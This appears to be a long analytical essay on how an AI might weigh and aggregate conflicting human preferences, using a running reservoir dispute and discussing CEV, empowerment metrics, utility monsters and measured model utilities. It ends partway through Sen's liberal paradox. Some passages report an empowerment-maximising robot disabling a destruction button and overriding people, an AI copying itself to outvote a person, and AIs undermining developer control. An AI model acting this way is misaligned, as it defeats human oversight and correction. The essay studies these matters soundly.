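Most methods for inferring goals assume that people choose well apart from random slips. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how wrong such an assumption can be before the inferred goals become wrong too. They think no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow settings. Standard methods, for example, usually ignore how people react to risk. They cite experiments in which inaccurate models led to large errors about goals, and more accurate models to smaller ones. So an AI with a roughly correct model of Ben would probably not conclude that he secretly wants low water, but it could still be wrong about why he wants it high.

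That matters because high water may be only a means to something else. If Ben wants it because of nesting birds, he has no reason to want it after they leave, but an AI that treats high water as his goal will keep protecting it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows, in a simple example, that when people value situations partly for what they lead to, learning from their choices can go badly wrong even if the AI confuses means with ends only slightly.

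A bias can also hide how much something matters to a person. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider someone who learns by trial and error which option to choose, while an AI sees the choices but not their outcomes. Suppose Ben fishes from two jetties. He has a good day 40 per cent of the time at one and 60 per cent at the other, but he mistakes half of his bad days for good ones, so the jetties seem to him to give good days 70 and 80 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that he would choose in exactly the same pattern as an unbiased man whose odds really were 70 and 80 per cent. The AI could therefore learn which jetty is better for Ben but think the difference is 10 percentage points when it is 20.

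The AI can do more if the bias depends on what Ben already believes. A person with confirmation bias discounts evidence against their own opinion. In the model, if the AI arranges enough failures in a row at Ben's favourite jetty, an unbiased Ben will give up on it, while one who is already confident and strongly biased will almost certainly keep going back. But the AI would have to spoil his fishing to find out whether he is biased. It would also have to know what counts as a failure for him, which is hard if his goal is opaque. If he goes to the jetty for the view, an empty net won't put him off, and the AI could mistake his contentment for bias.

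### When a person has no single ranking

Ben may also have no settled preference for the AI to discover. The gambles that produced his utility function required that he could rank any two options. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider people who have several utility functions and no fixed rate for trading one against another. If one of these functions favours Keep and another favours Lower, the two options are incomparable for that person.

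People who can't state their goals will still give an answer if the AI insists on one. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person who has to choose weighs the conflicting considerations, with weights that vary a little from one occasion to the next. Suppose Ben has two attachments to the reservoir that he can't put into words, one favouring high water by 10 units and the other favouring low water by 10. He gives the first a weight of 55 per cent on average, usually within 5 points either way, and the second gets the rest. He picks Keep whenever the first weight is above 50 per cent, which happens about 84 per cent of the time.

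The formula developers use to pool feedback would turn this 84 per cent into a preference of about 1.7 units for Keep. Yet if both of Ben's attachments were a hundred times as strong, he would still pick Keep 84 per cent of the time. The 1.7 units therefore reflect how steady his weights are and don't measure how much he has at stake.

Forced choices can also make an AI less likely to defer. Benavoli and colleagues model an AI that can either act or leave the decision to a person. If the AI is certain what the person wants but treats their choices as prone to error, it always does better by acting. A rational person who has to choose between incomparable options looks erratic, which gives such an AI a reason to act instead of leaving the decision to them.

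Their remedy is to let people answer that two options are incomparable. The AI then learns several utility functions for each person, and in one version acts only when an option is better on all of them. This seems like the right way to collect the data, and Ben could give that answer without explaining himself. But "I can't choose" might mean that he hardly sees a difference, or that he has a great deal to lose either way. A moderate payment for accepting Lower would probably persuade him in the first case but not in the second.

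### Acting on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agree.

Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one. The diamond is in box B, so granting his request would not get him what he wants. Similarly, Ben might ask for high water because he thinks his well will run dry otherwise. If the AI knows the well is safe, it could lower the water and claim to be serving him.

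Not every such claim is as easy to accept, and Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe what can go wrong:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is. If the AI can say only that a better-informed Ben would have a 30 per cent chance of wanting low water, his volition has spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Ben's volition would be muddled if he complained about high water whenever it was high and about low water whenever it was low.
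- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, Ben would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument first. At a long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky calls these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them, but they show that an opaque goal need not be confused. Ben asks for high water every time, so his wish has no muddle. But he can't explain it, and the AI may be unable to predict what he would want if he knew more, so his volition could have a lot of spread.

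The proposal permits the AI to override what Ben would choose today on the basis of what he would choose under better conditions. Yudkowsky thinks people should rarely do this to each other, because they extrapolate badly and are too ready to interfere for someone's own good. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should normally accept the friend's decision. But Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same limit to an AI that could foresee that someone's request would lead to disaster.

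Before the AI could correct Ben's errors, it would also have to separate them from his goals, and his behaviour doesn't show how. Yudkowsky imagines that the AI might have a complete readout of a person's brain. An example from Armstrong and Mindermann suggests how this could help. A poker player decides to match an opponent's bet. She may want to win and think his hand is weak, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his hand is strong. Her choice fits both explanations, but seeing the procedure in her head might show an observer which is true. The observer would still have to know what each part of the procedure stands for.

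### Ten per cent against sixty

Suppose the AI has somehow worked out what everyone would want. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a wish has more coherence when more people share it and when they hold it with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. Active opposition lowers its coherence, but muddled opposition lowers it less. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might therefore counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent.

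This is plausible, but it requires a rate of exchange. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 mildly want the water lowered, 10 strongly want it kept high, and the rest don't care. The result depends on how many mild wishes a strong one is worth, and on how much the AI discounts muddle:

| A strong wish is worth | Muddled wishes count in full | Muddled wishes count half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mild ones | Lower wins, 60 to 30 | Tie, 30 to 30 |
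| 6 mild ones | Tie, 60 to 60 | Keep wins, 60 to 30 |
| 12 mild ones | Keep wins, 120 to 60 | Keep wins, 120 to 30 |

Yudkowsky's definition of coherence includes no unit for strength or muddle, so it doesn't determine which row or column to use. Range normalisation wouldn't help, because with only two options the 60 would always win. If the AI could only narrow the rate to between 3 and 12, the dispute would remain unresolved.

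Even the components of how strongly people care can favor different people. Ana has a settled view about her field but no great feeling about it, while Ben may feel desperate about the water without having a worked-out view about it. An AI would side with Ben if it measured strength by emotion, and with Ana if it measured strength by how settled a person's reasons are.

### Blocking and steering

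Yudkowsky adds that it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific, so the AI should be slow to act on people's approval and listen carefully for objections. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, though it may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

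This caution suits opaque goals, because the AI can respect an objection it can't explain. It works less well when the AI has only two options, since blocking Lower means choosing Keep. Once Half is available, Ana could object only to Keep and Ben only to Lower, which leaves Half. But they would both give up Half for a suitable gamble between Lower and Keep.

How much an objection rules out also depends on how the AI describes the possibilities. Yudkowsky's rule requires less agreement when people want to avoid a narrower range of futures. If the AI lists three water levels, Ben's objection to Lower rules out one of the three. If it lists twenty levels close to Lower and counts them all as low, the same objection rules out nearly every level on the list.

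### How much agreement is enough

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents a later version of the proposal as an ideal for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are very confident they can align it, and as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt. The AI would do what most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want, and leave alone anything on which their wishes don't cohere. For example, it would stop a rogue AI from killing everyone but wouldn't interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings.

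Leaving things alone works for pizza because each person can choose their own, but the reservoir has only one level, which the AI sets. In Arbital's closest parallel, two people want juice and a helper can bring only one kind. If there is no kind they both like, the helper should find one that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. A coin toss would give Ana and Ben equal chances even if one of them cares far more.

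Arbital also rejects a majority vote and refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each party has a limited amount of influence and can use much of it on a decision that matters greatly to them. A few people who strongly opposed cruelty to animals could prevail over a majority who hardly cared. The model does put strength of concern on a scale, but in much the same way as normalisation. If everyone has the same limit, the AI learns what share of Ben's concern goes to the water, but not whether his total concern is larger than Ana's.

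In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to how this parliament would bargain. In Bostrom's original proposal, a randomly chosen party becomes dictator if the parties fail to agree. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and the others value a good future at 1, nothing at 0 and hell at −100. A random dictator is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the others, so they would do slightly better by giving the 1 per cent the whole future in return for not being tormented. Strong preferences can be malicious, so a rule that gives a determined minority enough influence to protect animals may also give another minority enough to force concessions from everyone else.

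None of this determines how much agreement the AI needs before it overrides the people who still disagree. A threshold of 51 per cent would come close to majority rule, and one of 100 per cent would let a single dissenter block anything. Arbital addresses the complaint that whoever chooses how to combine people's wishes is really deciding what the AI does. It answers that some choices are still less selfish than others, and that including everyone is less selfish than making oneself emperor. That is a good reason to count Ben, but it doesn't establish whether 60 or 90 per cent agreement is enough to override him.

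### Helping without knowing the goal

The other proposal is to protect Ben's ability to pursue his goal, whatever it is, without trying to infer it. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) suggested that an AI assistant could increase a person's control over their surroundings instead of guessing what they are trying to do. Researchers call this control "empowerment" and measure it by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. If Ben can pull one of four levers, and each has a different and certain result, he has 2 bits of empowerment, because there are 2² possible results. If all four levers do the same thing, he has none.

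*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, over a long enough period, an assistant that raises a person's empowerment also raises a lower bound on how well that person achieves their own goals. The simplest form of the proof assumes that all possible goals are equally likely. The assistant doesn't need to infer Ben's goal, but the guarantee applies to an average over possible goals, most of which Ben doesn't have.

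Someone else may pay for the help. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues put three agents on a grid of 25 squares. Walls and movable boxes block some of the paths. An assistant learns to help one agent, the user, while the other, a bystander, tries to reach goals of its own. Yang and colleagues count the bystander as disempowered if it has less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random. They tested 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant:

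| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when the assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when the assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal, and others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it did not help the user. The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander, probably because its movements got in the user's way. The simulated bystanders never adapted, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often real assistants would do this. But the results show that an AI working only for Ana could take away Ben's influence without aiming to harm him.

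Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both agents' empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved less as a result. The sum gave both agents equal weight, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no ground truth" about whom to prioritise.

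### A measure of everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build the concern for other people into the measure itself. They treat a goal as a set of situations that a person might want to bring about. For each possible goal, the AI estimates the chance that the person would achieve it if they had it. The estimate allows for the person's mistakes and for what everyone else, including the AI, is likely to do. If these chances are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

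*X* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …

*power* = log₂ *X*

A person who can be sure of achieving any one of four goals has 2 bits of power. The measure squares the chance of achieving each goal, which favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but four goals with a 50 per cent chance each are worth 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² is 1 and the base-2 logarithm of 1 is 0.

To combine people, the AI adds up 1/*X* for everyone and puts a minus sign in front. For Ana and Ben:

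*score* = −(1/*X*<sub>Ana</sub> + 1/*X*<sub>Ben</sub>)

(Heitzig and Potham make a further adjustment so that the AI avoids sacrificing power at one time for power at another. It doesn't change the comparisons below.)

This score strongly favours people with little power. If Ben's options fall from two to one, the score drops by 0.5. Giving a million options to someone else who starts with two can't make up for that, because their contribution rises only from −0.5 to just below 0. But if two farmers each go from two options to five, their combined gain of 0.6 outweighs Ben's loss, and the AI may take his last choice from him.

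Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive most of these formulas from axioms and show how to strengthen the protection. The AI adds up 1/*X*<sup>ξ</sup> instead, where ξ is an inequality parameter. Gains to as many as 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1 other people who have two options each then can't justify taking someone's last choice. That limit is one person when ξ is 1, three when it is 2 and seven when it is 3. So ξ determines how many farmers it takes to override Ben, as the upper limit on his loss did for rough comparisons.

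The 2025 paper tests the idea in a small simulation. A person stands behind a locked door that only a robot can open. The robot doesn't know where the person wants to go and treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

In other, mathematical examples, people make more mistakes with longer menus, so the robot should limit how many options it offers. Someone who picks the better of two options about 88 per cent of the time should get a menu of about six. If people give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, the robot should usually ask them to confirm an order once before obeying.

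Some of the behaviour is less welcome. The robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because pressing the button would permanently remove its help. It might also deceive people about each other if false beliefs helped them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since the robot would cause them only when doing so increased people's total power. But if someone wanted to press the button, the robot would override them on the grounds that this protects their power.

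### Power over the reservoir

Suppose that Lower and Keep are the only possible goals, and that neither Ana nor Ben makes mistakes. The AI doesn't use what they have told it, so it treats each of them as equally likely to want either level. It can then compare ways of controlling the sluice:

| Who controls the water | Ana's power | Ben's power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI always keeps it high | 0 bits | 0 bits | −2 |
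| Ana alone | 1 bit | −1 bit | −2.5 |
| Whoever wins a coin toss | 0.17 bits | 0.17 bits | −1.78 |
| It stays high unless both want it low | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits | −1.6 |
| It stays low unless both want it high | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits | −1.6 |

In the fourth row, for example, Ana is sure to get high water if she wants it, but has a 50 per cent chance of getting low water if she wants that, because Ben may want it too. Her *X* is 1² + 0.5², or 1.25.

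The two rules that require agreement do best. Requiring agreement is attractive because the AI can give Ben a say without understanding his reasons. But the real Ana and Ben disagree, so one rule gives Ben his way, the other gives Ana hers, and both have the same score. The result would be the same even if Ben cared a thousand times as much as Ana.

The AI might break the tie by counting what else each person could do. Suppose Ana could use her field in four ways with low water and two with high water, while Ben could use the shore in two ways with low water and four with high water. Lower and Keep both score −0.75. If the AI counts walking on the exposed shore and walking a dog there as separate goals, Ben has three ways to use the shore with low water. Lower then scores −0.58 and wins.

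The AI has overridden Ben because of a change in how it describes his walks. It might even count low water as a benefit to him. If low water gave Ben five ways to use the shore and high water gave him four, he would have more power when the water was low, although he would have lost the only thing he cared about.

### Bits as a common scale

Heitzig and Potham argue that because the chance of achieving a goal always lies between 0 and 1, using it avoids the problem of "utility monsters", people whose utilities are so large that they outweigh everyone else's. This limits how much any one goal can count. But the limit is the same for everyone, so a given chance of achieving a goal counts equally whether the person would give up a house for it or barely notice. Range normalisation relies on a similar assumption about each person's best and worst outcomes.

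So the measure compares how much Ana and Ben can do instead of how much they care. This also requires a common scale, because the score treats one bit of Ana's power as equal to one bit of Ben's. The AI can estimate chances from a model of how the world works, which helps when it can't read Ben's mind. But the number of bits also depends on which goals are listed and how finely the AI divides them. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a poor choice of either could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets, and they call for independent testing.

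They also suggest a compromise, in which the AI gradually learns which goals people are likely to have and gives those more weight. Ben's wish for high water could then count for more than walks he never takes. But the AI would again have to infer his goals from his behaviour, and learning that he probably wants high water would not show how much he wants it.

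## When the AI has preferences of its own

So far the AI has judged between Ana and Ben without wanting anything for itself. Suppose it also prefers low water, and tells Ben it is opening the sluice because it cares far more than he does. If the AI is right that it cares more, and whoever cares less should give way, Ben has no obvious answer.

### The utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick used a case like this against utilitarianism. He imagined a "utility monster" that always gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. If an apple gives most people one unit of pleasure and gives the monster a hundred, total pleasure is greatest when the monster gets every apple. Nozick thought it unacceptable to require everyone to sacrifice themselves for the monster.

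Derek Parfit doubted that we can imagine such a being, since its happiness would have to outweigh the misery of billions of people. *Negative Utility Monsters* describes a monster that begins in terrible suffering, which other people's sacrifices would relieve. Its demand for those sacrifices may then seem less unreasonable. By that reasoning, an AI in agony while the water was high would have a better case than one that was already content but would enjoy low water enormously.

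Both versions compare pleasure or suffering. An AI that appeals only to its preferences has a harder case to make. Abram Demski points out that calling one party's preferences much stronger than another's is meaningless until we choose a scale. Range normalisation would treat the AI as one more party and give it a scale no longer than Ana's. To argue that it cares more, the AI needs a scale on which parties can differ and which rescaling doesn't affect.

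### Counting noticeable differences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive as equal for everyone. In 1952 Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz made a similar proposal for preferences, counting the levels that each person can distinguish and giving a move of one level the same importance whoever makes it. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived a sum of this kind from axioms in 1975, and Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derived it from different axioms.

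Psychologists call the smallest difference that a person reliably detects a just noticeable difference. By convention, "reliably" usually means 75 per cent of the time. In an example by the psychologist Duncan Luce, someone who likes sugar in their coffee can't tell a cup from the same cup with one more grain, so they have no preference between the two. The same is true of each further grain, yet they clearly prefer a spoonful to none. Luce's theory allows for this by adding a threshold, δ. A person prefers *x* to *y* only if the utility *u*(*x*) exceeds *u*(*y*) by more than δ.

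If we multiply Ben's utilities by 10, his threshold also becomes 10 times larger, so the number of threshold-sized steps between Lower and Keep stays the same. An observer could in principle find that number from Ben's choices, without Ben having to give a reason for them.

Argenziano and Gilboa prove that a planner must add up these steps under the following conditions:

- Each person's preferences fit Luce's theory, respond continuously to what the person has, and have no upper or lower limit. There is always something noticeably better and something noticeably worse.
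- The planner's own ranking also has a threshold.
- If only one person's goods change, the planner prefers the change exactly when that person does. Argenziano and Gilboa call this Consistency.

By Consistency, when Ana gains exactly one step and nobody else's goods change, the planner's score also rises by exactly one step, whatever Ben has. The same goes for Ben. Every step therefore adds the same amount to the score, and the score must be a sum:

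*score* = *u*<sub>Ana</sub> ÷ δ<sub>Ana</sub> + *u*<sub>Ben</sub> ÷ δ<sub>Ben</sub> + a constant

Each party's weight is thus the inverse of the smallest difference it can notice. This formula is exact only for outcomes that are a whole number of steps apart for everyone. The result depends mainly on the requirement that the planner ignore differences too small for the person concerned to notice. If the planner only had to agree with people's noticeable preferences, it could give some people extra weight or use a rule that isn't a sum.

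Ng points out that Consistency makes sense only if people have private goods and care about nobody else's. The reservoir would meet this condition only with the imaginary wall from Harsanyi's proof. Ng instead suggests holding other people's utility fixed, whatever happens to their goods, but acknowledges that applying the theorem would then require more than choices alone.

Suppose Ana prefers Lower and can distinguish 4 steps between Lower and Keep, while Ben prefers Keep and can distinguish 10. Keep wins by 10 to 4. If the AI can distinguish 1,000 steps and also wants the water low, Lower wins by 1,004 to 10, and it would take 101 people like Ben for Keep to win.

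The axiom Ng used in 1975 could even let such an AI get its way without Ben noticing. The axiom approves a change if at least half of the parties prefer it and nobody prefers things as they were. Suppose only the AI and Ben have a stake, and the AI lowers the water in nearly a thousand equal stages, each just large enough for the AI to notice. Ben can't notice any single stage, so the axiom approves all of them, and he ends up about ten steps worse off. Argenziano and Gilboa similarly object that the axiom would let society take a cent from someone who won't notice the loss and give it to someone who will notice the gain. They think this feels like deception. Ng replies that their weighted sum would approve the same transfer. That seems right, but it is at least as much an objection to the sum as a defense of the axiom.

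### Whether noticing more means caring more

A possible objection is that an AI might detect tiny differences between options without caring much about any of them. One version of this objection misunderstands the theory, which counts steps in preference rather than detectable differences. A hydrologist who can tell water levels apart to the millimetre, but doesn't mind which one the AI chooses, has no steps in preference between them.

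In many human cases, the number of steps does seem to match how much something matters. Argenziano and Gilboa give the example of a disabled driver who notices every 100 metres between the car and the door, while other drivers hardly notice the walk. A starving person notices 10 cents' worth of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day probably wouldn't notice another dollar's worth of anything. The theory therefore supports reserved parking and progressive taxes without assuming that the disabled or the poor have stronger claims.

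It gives a less attractive answer when two people must divide a fine bottle of wine and an ordinary one. A connoisseur sees many steps between them and a layperson sees few, so the connoisseur gets the fine wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that this seems unfair because we suspect that the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine, and that the connoisseur may have learned by being rich enough to drink it. In their two-period model, people become more sensitive to fine wine by drinking it. Giving the layperson some of it now can then produce the largest total, even though the connoisseur gets less, because afterwards two people will be able to enjoy it fully.

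This reply helps a layperson who can learn, but Ben still loses if he can't become more discerning. The reply could also help the AI. If a large total justifies spending resources to make someone more sensitive, and making software more sensitive takes fewer resources than educating people, the planner should spend them on the software.

The bigger problem is that developers can change how many steps an AI distinguishes without changing its preferences. A language model's temperature setting controls how random its choices are. If a model chooses between two answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, halving the temperature doubles the number of steps between them. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the answer it scores higher, however small the gap. Its threshold is then zero and its weight is infinite, even though its preference about the reservoir is no stronger than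 before.

A defender could fix one temperature for every AI, but whoever chose it would also be choosing how much weight the AI's preferences get. The noise in different people's minds has similar biological causes, which gives us some reason to treat one person's step as roughly equal to another's, but that reason doesn't extend to software.

### Copies

If every party has an equal say, the AI doesn't need strong preferences to get its way, because it can make more parties. Suppose the AI and Ben are the only parties and disagree about the water. Under range normalisation they tie, but if the AI makes one copy of itself, Lower, the AI's preferred option, wins 2 to 1.

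Bargaining has the same weakness if every copy must consent. The table also shows how Nash's rule would divide £900 if each pound added the same utility for everyone and nobody got anything without an agreement.

| Copies of the AI, including the original | Range sum, Lower against Keep | Ben's share of £900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | £450 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | £300 |
| 8 | 8 to 1 | £100 |

A rule that favours whoever is worst off is safer in this respect. If the AI is better off than Ben, adding eight equally well-off copies of the AI doesn't change who is worst off. But an AI that could make a copy worse off than Ben could use that copy to get its way.

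The obvious remedy is to give all the copies a single share, which works while they are identical and want the same thing. But copies that run separately will have different experiences and may come to want different things, so someone must decide when they have become separate parties. Developers face a similar problem when they try to give near-identical answers less weight in training. The stakes are higher here because, if the copies can suffer, treating eight as one ignores most of the suffering.

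Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have considered digital minds with much stronger claims than any human. Such minds might gain more well-being from the same resources because they run faster, cost less to keep alive or can feel more intense pleasure. They might also have a higher moral status, so that an equal benefit to them counts for more. Nozick's case is easier to imagine with digital minds than it was for Parfit, because people can copy software quickly, and a huge population of copies could take the monster's place.

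Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans and such minds could often both do well. If digital minds received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans kept 0.01 per cent, the total would be almost as large as if digital minds had everything. Humans might also be nearly as well off as if they had everything, provided digital minds made the world vastly richer. This is a good argument for compromise when the parties can divide what they want. It is weaker in the reservoir case, because 0.01 per cent of the water would be no use to Ben.

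### What an altruist owes a paperclip maximiser

These calculations assume that an AI's preferences count. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests this assumption with the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. An altruist who wants to help others on their own terms seems to have some reason to make paperclips for it.

Carlsmith thinks that being nice to someone whose values differ from ours means giving their preferences some weight for their own sake. On this view, we should treat the AI with respect, help it when doing so takes little from us, and not kill or enslave it. But Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism, which would give weight to whatever anyone wants. That theory could require us to devote the world to paperclips if there were enough paperclip maximisers, or to let someone suffer if there were enough sadists.

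It is also unclear what makes a preference count. Carlsmith has elsewhere imagined an AI that lies awake hoping for more paperclips, and he feels some pull to make a few for it even if it will never know. He feels much less pull if the AI is an unconscious factory that turns metal into paperclips. Yet both could make the same choices, and so have the same utility function and the same number of noticeable steps. If only the first one's preferences matter, the AI at the reservoir can't prove from its choices that its preferences count, however consistent those choices are.

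Carlsmith also describes a group of law-abiding humans who love paperclips and fill their gardens with boxes of them. Most people in a liberal society would think this odd but none of their business. We could take the same attitude toward an AI that made paperclips from its own property, without deciding how much it cared about them. But the reservoir isn't the AI's property. If the AI lowers the water to satisfy its own preferences, it is using its control of something that Ana and Ben share.

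### What language models choose

Researchers can measure what language models choose without settling whether the models' preferences count morally. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or physicists discovering a new particle. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, swapping the order for half of them because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

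To turn the choices into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues gave every outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for noise. The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into 50 per cent and a large gap into nearly 100 per cent. They adjusted the averages and variances to match the observed choices, then tested the result on pairs they had held back. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the utilities predicted the preferred option 92 per cent of the time, against about 50 per cent for a program that answered at random. Larger models had more consistent preferences, and the largest had cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested.

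The researchers also estimated how models trade lives in different countries. For each country they fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives, so each doubling adds the same amount of utility. They then found how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, although a model may deny such preferences when someone asks about them directly.

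The wording of the questions makes these rates hard to interpret. The model was told that the options were "observations about the state of the world" and had to choose which implied state it preferred, so it might judge each option as a piece of news. For example, if it learns that doctors saved someone in the United States from malaria, it may infer that malaria is spreading there, which is bad news even though the patient survived. A critic who reran some of the experiments found that the gaps between countries were much smaller when the prompt made clear that only one of the two outcomes would happen.

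Mantas Mazeika replied that the questions concerned terminal illness, which exists everywhere, and thought it fair to say the models valued some lives above others. But Mazeika also reported that the exchange rates moved much closer to one for one when models could reason before answering. The original paper had found similar utilities across seven languages and after changes such as typing errors and new labels for the options. Those tests show that the answers were stable under superficial changes, but not whether the models were comparing the value of lives or of pieces of news. If an AI would value lives differently after reasoning, it seems a poor guide to whom it should override.

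Even accurate exchange rates would compare outcomes only on GPT-4o's own scale, so they would not show that it cares more than a person does.

Noticeable differences would provide a common scale, but Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more decisively. If a model's weight depended on how small a difference it could notice, developers would tend to give their models more weight with each more capable release.

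Developers can also change what a model prefers. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. That could make a model less biased. But a company that wanted low water could use the same technique to train an AI to prefer it too, then count the AI's preference as independent support. Upbringing also shapes people's preferences, but Ana can't train someone overnight to share hers.

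### Satisfying preferences that cost little

Sometimes people can give an AI what it wants without deciding how strongly it wants it. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that developers should often do this. Redwood Research's main concern is that an AI with unintended preferences might deceive or disempower people to satisfy them. If developers can easily satisfy those preferences, refusing creates needless conflict. Redwood Research compares this to hunger. Good people want food too, but many people would steal if they had no other way to eat.

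Suppose an AI wants high scores from its training process. The developers could compute a training update as if the AI had received the top score, then leave the deployed model unchanged. This would be an easy way to satisfy the AI if it cared only about the update and not about which version people went on to use. At the reservoir, the AI may want low water only because its developers score it on maintenance costs. They could give it full marks whatever the water level, and it would no longer have a stake in the dispute.

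To find out how much is enough, Redwood Research proposes offering the AI a real choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble, and adjusting the payment until the AI is indifferent. The gamble might give a 99 per cent chance of the cheap outcome the AI wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome it would get if the developers caught it misbehaving. If the best cheap outcome counts as 1 and the neutral outcome as 0, the adjusted payment is worth 0.99. These numbers come from the AI's own gambles, as Ana's 0.6 for Half came from hers, so nobody has to compare the AI with a person.

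The developers then pay the AI unless they catch it undermining their control. If the AI is sure they will pay, its cheap preferences give it no reason to cheat unless its chance of success is above 99 per cent. If it thinks there is only an 80 per cent chance they will pay, a chance of success just above 79 per cent is enough to give it a reason. The method therefore depends on developers being honest, including during the experiments.

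Whether to satisfy an AI's unintended preferences also depends on what else it wants. If most of them are easy to satisfy but it also wants power, satisfying the easy ones may leave it free to concentrate on power. Redwood Research accepts that this could sometimes be a decisive reason not to satisfy them. It also would not rely on this approach to restrain an AI far more powerful than humanity. Satisfying an AI's preferences could make it lazier, but it might also improve the AI's work on tasks that people find hard to check, because the AI would have less reason to chase a good score.

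The AI may not say what it wants, either. In a small test, Redwood Research offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. Claude generally denied having preferences of its own. It may have no such preferences, or it may have denied them because it expected people to disapprove, so its goals are as hard to know as Ben's.

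Preferences that are cheap to satisfy once can also become expensive when there are many copies of the AI. Spending $50 on one task is minor, but spending it on each of a million tasks comes to $50 million, and people would then have to ask whether the AI's preferences were worth that much. The same question arises immediately if the AI wants low water for its own sake and won't accept anything else, because satisfying it then means that Ben loses out.

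## Rights, consent and the rules given to deployed AI systems

People seem to have a say over some things that other people's wishes can't outweigh, and a rule that only adds up wishes leaves this out. Suppose we could reliably measure how strongly people care, and found that Ana cares twice as much about the reservoir as Ben does. That would be a good reason to lower the water. But if she also cared twice as much as Ben about the colour of his front door, hardly anyone would say that the AI should have it repainted.

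### Prude, Lewd and the book

In 1970 Sen showed that giving each person the final say over some personal matter can conflict with the principle that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. In his example, two people, Prude and Lewd, have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd, whom it might corrupt. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he enjoys imagining Prude's discomfort. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

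Now suppose an AI ranks the three outcomes. It lets each man decide about his own reading, and it respects unanimity.

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, since Lewd isn't reading it in either case. Prude prefers nobody, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
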